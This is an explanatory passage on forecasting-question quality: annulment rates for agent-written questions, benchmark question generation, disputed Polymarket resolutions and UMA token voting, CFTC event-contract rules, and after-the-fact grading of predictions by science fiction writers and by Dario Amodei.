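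Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a single-model system that resolved 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. Bosse and colleagues' 95% estimate covers a mixture of topics, so accuracy may differ widely from one topic to another.

Errors in the recorded outcomes probably didn't decide which model forecast best. Gemini 3 Pro, which had also helped to resolve the questions, came first with a Brier score of 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.149. If 5% of the outcomes were wrong, Gemini would have needed an average advantage of 0.30 on those questions to account for the whole gap, which is implausibly large for two models working from the same research.

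### Whether 4% beats 8%

Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, and compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. They counted 3 out of 100, then applied a standard adjustment for small samples that adds one imaginary annulled question and one imaginary good one, giving 4 out of 102. In the abstract they present the result as better than Metaculus, but in the discussion they call the two rates comparable.

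The 95% interval for the estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it just includes the Metaculus figure. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 questions would have three or fewer annulments only about 4% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the difference, but it is not the most likely explanation.

The larger problem is that the two sets of questions differ. All the automated questions closed within about three months, whereas Metaculus specialises partly in forecasts ten or more years ahead, which leaves much more time for a source to disappear or a definition to become outdated. One expert decided which automated questions to annul, while on Metaculus the staff decide and forecasters with a stake in the result can point out problems. The paper gives no source for the 8% and doesn't say which years or kinds of question it covers.

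A fair comparison of questions written by agents and by people would match them by topic and length, then have the same people resolve both sets without knowing who wrote them. Until someone does that, the evidence shows that agents can write short-term questions that rarely need annulment, but not that they write them better than people do.

### Questions from recurring data

A simpler way to get resolvable questions is to generate them from data that somebody already publishes regularly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for some of its questions. At its launch, the benchmark had 6,435 basic questions. A program generated 4,375 of them by filling in templates with data from five sources, and the rest came from forecasting sites and betting markets. One template produces questions about whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10%.

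These questions rarely have problems with wording or sources, because each template needs checking only once. They can also cover long periods with little effort, since the program sets eight forecast intervals, from one week to ten years. If the publisher later revises a figure, the benchmark uses the latest version, so the answer to a question can change after it has been resolved. Larkfield's question would need a similar rule in case the company corrected its accounts.

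Templates can produce questions whose answers nobody needs. One question in the July 2024 set is whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on 21 July, and one of the eight later dates is 17 January 2025. Weather station data will resolve this clearly, but a forecaster needs only to know that January is colder than July. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes a similar criticism of questions about chess players' ratings in *ForecastBench* and podcast rankings in a Metaculus series for AI forecasters.

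Questions taken from forecasting sites are usually more interesting, but they keep any flaws in the original. One Metaculus question in the benchmark asks whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, will fall below 50% of world banana exports in any year up to 2034. The criteria that Karger and colleagues reproduce name no source and don't say whether to measure exports by weight or by value. These omissions may never matter if the Cavendish stays far above 50%. Until a site resolves one of its questions, the benchmark scores forecasts by how close they are to the site's crowd forecast, so a forecaster who correctly disagrees with the crowd gets no credit for it until then.

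### Questions from old news

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by writing questions about events that have already happened and giving them to a model whose training data ends before those events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated 744,963 questions this way from about 248,000 news articles. A validation step kept 40% of them. Further steps chose the best question from each article, removed wording that gave away the answer, and restricted the kinds of answer and the dates, which left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the original set.

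That is lower than the 11% that survived at FutureSearch, but the two figures don't show which drafts were better, because some of these later steps removed questions that had nothing wrong with them. The leaks did matter, since a model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints in the wording.

Questions written from old news are easy to resolve because the answer is already known, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that they are often too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. For example, if an article reports that Larkfield recalled 3,112 lamps because of a faulty switch, a program might generate the question "Will Larkfield recall more than 3,000 lamps because of a faulty switch?" Such an oddly specific question hints that the answer is yes.

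News coverage also determines which questions exist. If a company closes in 2024, journalists write less about it in 2025, and a program that generates questions from 2025 articles will produce fewer about it than a forecaster in early 2024 would have. *Pitfalls* recommends keeping only questions for which a checker could have confirmed every possible outcome. Larkfield's question meets that condition, because the same accounts would show either 60,000 lamps or 30,000. The condition rules out questions about obscure events that reporters would mention only if they happened.

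### The cost of precision

A question can be easy to resolve and still miss what people wanted to know. The FutureSearch agents wrote a question asking whether a main decision at the COP30 climate summit would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels", which anyone can check by searching the text. But if governments had agreed on "phasing out fossil fuels", a literal reading would give "no", although most people who cared about the question would have said yes.

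The agents' instructions encouraged this kind of substitution. They suggested replacing "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" with a question about whether either side would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". The new question would resolve as "no" if there were a naval blockade with no missiles, and could resolve as "yes" after a brief exchange of fire that ended the next day. Even a forecaster who understood the politics perfectly would have to guess how the fighting might start.

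Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question and suggests asking for the country's score in a 2050 report on political freedom instead. The score will be a definite number if the report still exists, but a country can become less free without collapsing. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators are supposed to check that a question's headline doesn't claim more or less than its criteria. This stops readers from mistaking a forecast of the freedom score for a forecast of collapse, but they still don't have the forecast they wanted.

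Asking several precise questions can recover some of the lost meaning. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus proposes separate questions on whether the country will lose first place in GDP, whether the dollar will lose its leading role as a reserve currency, and whether government debt will pass 200% of GDP. Larkfield's question could similarly be asked alongside others about revenue and about returns the following January, in case the company reaches 50,000 by pushing unwanted stock onto shops in December. Forecasters would know more, but if the answers conflicted, somebody would still have to decide whether sales had been "strong".

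Precision also affects which questions get asked. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* and FutureSearch both discarded most of their drafts, and FutureSearch's agents had to avoid questions whose data would appear after December. A question about whether a new law had been announced could pass, but one about whether the law had worked usually couldn't. For people, the obstacle is effort. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that many users of the betting site Manifold wouldn't bother to write questions if it required the precision of Metaculus. The commenter adds that even on Metaculus, the official answer sometimes differs from the obvious one because of a technicality.

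Another approach is to write down a question's purpose as well as its rules. *systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, also on LessWrong, discusses how much to settle in advance with detailed rules and how much to leave to stated principles for someone to apply later. Whoever writes Larkfield's question could state that it is meant to measure real demand from cyclists, and let a named judge exclude lamps that the company sold to itself. That would protect the question from tricks its author hadn't thought of. But forecasters would then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the sales, and the clairvoyant would need to know that decision before answering.

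## Disputed outcomes and predictions graded after the fact

Forecasters on betting sites have to predict both what will happen and how somebody will apply a question's rules. Polymarket, one of the largest sites, sells "yes" and "no" shares in questions about the news, and each share on the winning side pays a dollar. In three disputes there from 2025 and 2026, traders largely agreed on what had happened but not on whether it met the criteria.

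Cases like these show how written criteria can fail, but not how often, because reporters seldom write about markets that settle smoothly. UMA, the voting system that settles Polymarket's disputes, has resolved thousands of them without incident, according to DL News. Disputes over wording may not be the most common kind, since *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* traced most disputes to late or conflicting reports.

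### Zelensky's suit

In February 2025 a television correspondent criticised the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, for not wearing a suit to a meeting with Donald Trump. Polymarket later ran a market on whether Zelensky would wear one before July. Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), which sides with the "yes" bettors, paraphrases the rule. The answer was "yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June and credible reporting confirmed it.

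At a NATO summit in late June, Zelensky wore a black military-style jacket and a black shirt. Vuk Digital counted more than 50 media outlets that called this a suit. "Yes" bettors thought this settled the matter, because the rule made credible reporting the test. But the rule can also be read as relying on reporters only to establish what he wore. On that reading, whether the clothes were a suit remains open, because nobody had defined the word.

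Traders who bet "no" also had a precedent. Bankless points out that an identical market in May had resolved to "no" even though Zelensky had worn a similar outfit while it was open. A trader who knew about that decision had good reason to expect the same result again, but the rule did not mention it.

UMA's voters voted on the question three times. In disputes over proposals made on 25 and 30 June, more than 90% of the voting power supported "no suit yet". In the last dispute, on 4 July, 93.25% supported "no" and 5.44% supported "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The "unknown" option, the closest to annulling the question, received 0.02%. The market closed as "no" on 8 July after $242 million of trading. That total counts a share again each time someone resells it, so bettors lost much less.

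### What a token vote measures

Anyone who disagrees with a proposed Polymarket result can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it, and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have committed to voting. Ballots stay secret until the vote ends, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

The penalty should discourage people from voting for obvious falsehoods, but it also encourages them to vote with the expected majority. Suppose a token holder thinks Zelensky wore a suit but sees a 90% chance that "no" will win. Voting "yes" carries a 90% risk of the penalty and voting "no" only a 10% risk, whatever he wore. The May precedent made it easy to guess how the majority would vote. A 93% vote for "no" is therefore weak evidence that holders of 93% of the voting power thought the outfit wasn't a suit.

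Critics also object that token holders can bet on the markets they judge. Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction* describes a large holder with three accounts of about two million tokens each, who voted from all three but revealed only one vote. Some traders suspected the holder of voting both ways and revealing whichever vote matched the majority, but nobody has shown that this happened. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports accusations of manipulation after both the initial "yes" and the final "no".

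Defenders reply that large holders have a reason to vote honestly because a corrupt decision would make their tokens less valuable. But someone with $10 million in tokens who could win $2 million by voting dishonestly would lose money overall only if the price fell by more than 20%. The argument is even weaker when the question is vaguely worded, since a self-interested vote for a defensible reading looks the same as an honest one and may not lower the price. According to Particle News, one of UMA's co-founders defended the integrity of the suit vote but promised to consider reforms.

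Critics have a stronger example in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal. It resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement, and a large token holder's votes helped keep that result, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*. About $7 million was at stake. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. Better wording of the question might not have helped, because critics say the voters ignored the facts.

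### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, with more than $10.5 million bet on it. For a "yes", the rule quoted by Quartz required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". A "consensus of credible sources" was to decide the outcome, according to a New York Times report quoted in Briefly's *War Profiteers Furious After Polymarket Refuses to Pay Out*.

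Many bettors thought that sending troops into a capital by force was plainly an invasion. They could also point to Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela, which sounds like he intended to take control. Polymarket treated the raid as a mission to capture one man. It said in a note on its website that Trump's statement wasn't enough to make it an invasion, partly because he had also mentioned talks with the Venezuelan government.

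Polymarket's reading fits the written rule better, since the soldiers took Maduro and left. But the rule made the answer depend on a motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. The phrase "any portion" made the question even harder to settle, because the soldiers must have controlled the compound for a short time and the rule set no minimum area or duration. The presence of soldiers in a country is much easier to observe than their government's intent, and another Polymarket contract, on whether US forces would be in Venezuela, resolved to "yes" after the same raid.

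News reports also disagreed about whether the decision settled the bets. Brow's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* describes the market as settled, while Quartz describes millions of dollars in bets as unresolved. The difference matters to traders because, if a contract's deadline is still ahead, deciding that one raid doesn't count leaves "yes" bettors with a chance of winning later.

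Polymarket, not the token holders, produced this interpretation. It had written the contract and run the market, and it published the note explaining what the contract meant after the event, when people had already bet money. A company that does all three will look biased to the people who lost, even if it has no stake in the outcome.

### A sale before the deadline, disclosed after it

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying and holding bitcoin. In 2026 Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Strategy later disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, according to Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute*.

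Traders who had bet on "yes" argued that the date of the sale should decide the question. Others argued that the disclosure also had to arrive by the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that UMA's voters upheld "no". When a rule gives one date without specifying whether it applies to the sale or to the disclosure, voters have to choose.

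One trader, who uses the name willo2, accused Polymarket of changing the rules and said that UMA's voters then had to follow them. He claimed to have lost $500,000, partly because the market stayed open on 1 June and he bought more "yes" shares. This is only his account, but if the market did stay open after the sale became public, traders were then betting only on how voters would read the rule, and the price no longer forecast anything about Strategy.

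### What the 2026 US rules cover

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets registered in the United States. A registered exchange can list a new contract if it certifies at least one business day ahead that the contract complies with the law. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020, according to a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Exchanges must also enforce their contracts' terms, but this duty doesn't help much when traders disagree about what a term means.

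In June, the CFTC (2026) proposed a list of factors for deciding whether certain contracts are contrary to the public interest. One is whether the settlement criteria are "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable". Ambiguous, overly complex or misleading criteria count against a contract, and so does the lack of a suitable procedure for disputes. No single factor is decisive. On 4 December, the agency approved a final rule that adds these public-interest guidelines to its regulations as Appendix F, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

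The review applies only to contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity. Under the final rule, a contract "involves" one of these only if the activity determines how the contract settles, according to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. If a registered exchange listed contracts like the three disputed ones, the review would therefore cover the one on the invasion of Venezuela but probably not those on Zelensky's clothes or Strategy's bitcoin. Other CFTC measures that autumn dealt with matters such as advertising to retail customers and the legal definition of a swap, which Tupikova (2026) discusses in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*.

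For war contracts, the June proposal does much more than ask for clearer terms. It calls these contracts "highly likely" to be against the public interest, partly because the "fog of war" can make it uncertain whether an event took place. In Venezuela, by contrast, the main facts were public within hours, and the difficulty was the word "intended". The CFTC also recognises that prohibition may lead traders to move to foreign markets with less supervision. Ambiguous contracts could then continue to trade where the agency has no power over their wording.

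### Grading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Unlike even a badly written contract, most public predictions have no deadline and no one assigned to settle them, so anyone who grades them later must first decide which statements were predictions and what would have made them true.

In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, graded predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three thought seriously about future technology but are famous for their stories, so the choice was meant to avoid the bias of selecting people known for accurate forecasts. Arb graded each prediction as correct or incorrect, or put it in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses.

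The table gives the results, with the hit rate calculated in three ways. The standard rate leaves out the ambiguous predictions and near misses.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Standard hit rate | Rate if those count as wrong | Rate if those count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
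| Heinlein | 13 | 22 | 7 | 37% | 31% | 48% |

The middle category holds 69 of the 433 predictions, or 16%. It includes near misses, so fewer than 69 were too vague to grade. Even so, how this category is counted changes Asimov's hit rate by 21 percentage points and determines whether he or Clarke ranks first. The standard rate leaves these predictions out, which lets an author avoid a miss by being vague. Dropping opinions from a factuality score has the same drawback.

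The grader's earlier decision about which statements count as predictions also affects the results, but less visibly. Heinlein, for instance, mentioned space travel in passing while discussing retirement on the Moon. A grader has to decide whether the aside was a separate prediction, and whether Heinlein meant travel by a few astronauts or by large numbers of people. If the grader discards it as a casual remark, it drops out of the total and isn't even listed among the ambiguous predictions.

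Other predictions need much less interpretation. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use telephone screens to see the person they were calling, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. People now do all of this on smartphones. But a hit rate, like factual precision, counts a bold prediction like this the same as a safe guess.

### Whose code, and what counts as writing it

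Recent forecasts about AI can be just as hard to grade, even when they contain a number and a date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at a public event that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The first deadline was September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share.

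On the broadest reading, he meant all the code anyone writes. His reference to "a world" supports this reading, and by that standard the forecast failed. More than six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates are rough, but even if they were far off, the share would still be well short of 90%. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also judged the forecast against the whole industry and concluded that it was nowhere near coming true.

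Other people thought Amodei meant code at Anthropic, partly because he had introduced the forecast with "we are finding". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopts this reading as the charitable one. Amodei later made a remark to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that news outlets reasonably took to mean AI had reached 90% at Anthropic. Redwood Research doubted that this was true even seven months after the forecast. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei* questions whether the narrower reading is charitable, since AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work than at one building something new.

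By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Cherny has an interest in promoting the tool, but he was in a good position to know. If he was right, the 12-month forecast came true early for Anthropic, whether or not the 90% forecast had been late. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the forecast after a year, describes an initial expectation that it would look laughable, and concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in putting it too simply.

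The choice of measure can change the answer even for one company. Suppose AI tools write 9,000 lines in a month and engineers write 1,000, so AI's share is 90%. If the company throws away 6,000 of the AI's lines before release and keeps all the engineers' lines, AI wrote 3,000 of the 4,000 lines that customers receive, or 75%. Neither figure shows who did the harder part, such as deciding what the program should do.

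The word "may" keeps the 12-month forecast from being proved wrong on any reading because, like "serious possibility" in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, it fits very different levels of confidence. Cherny's report can show that the outcome happened at one company, but not how confident Amodei had been that it would.
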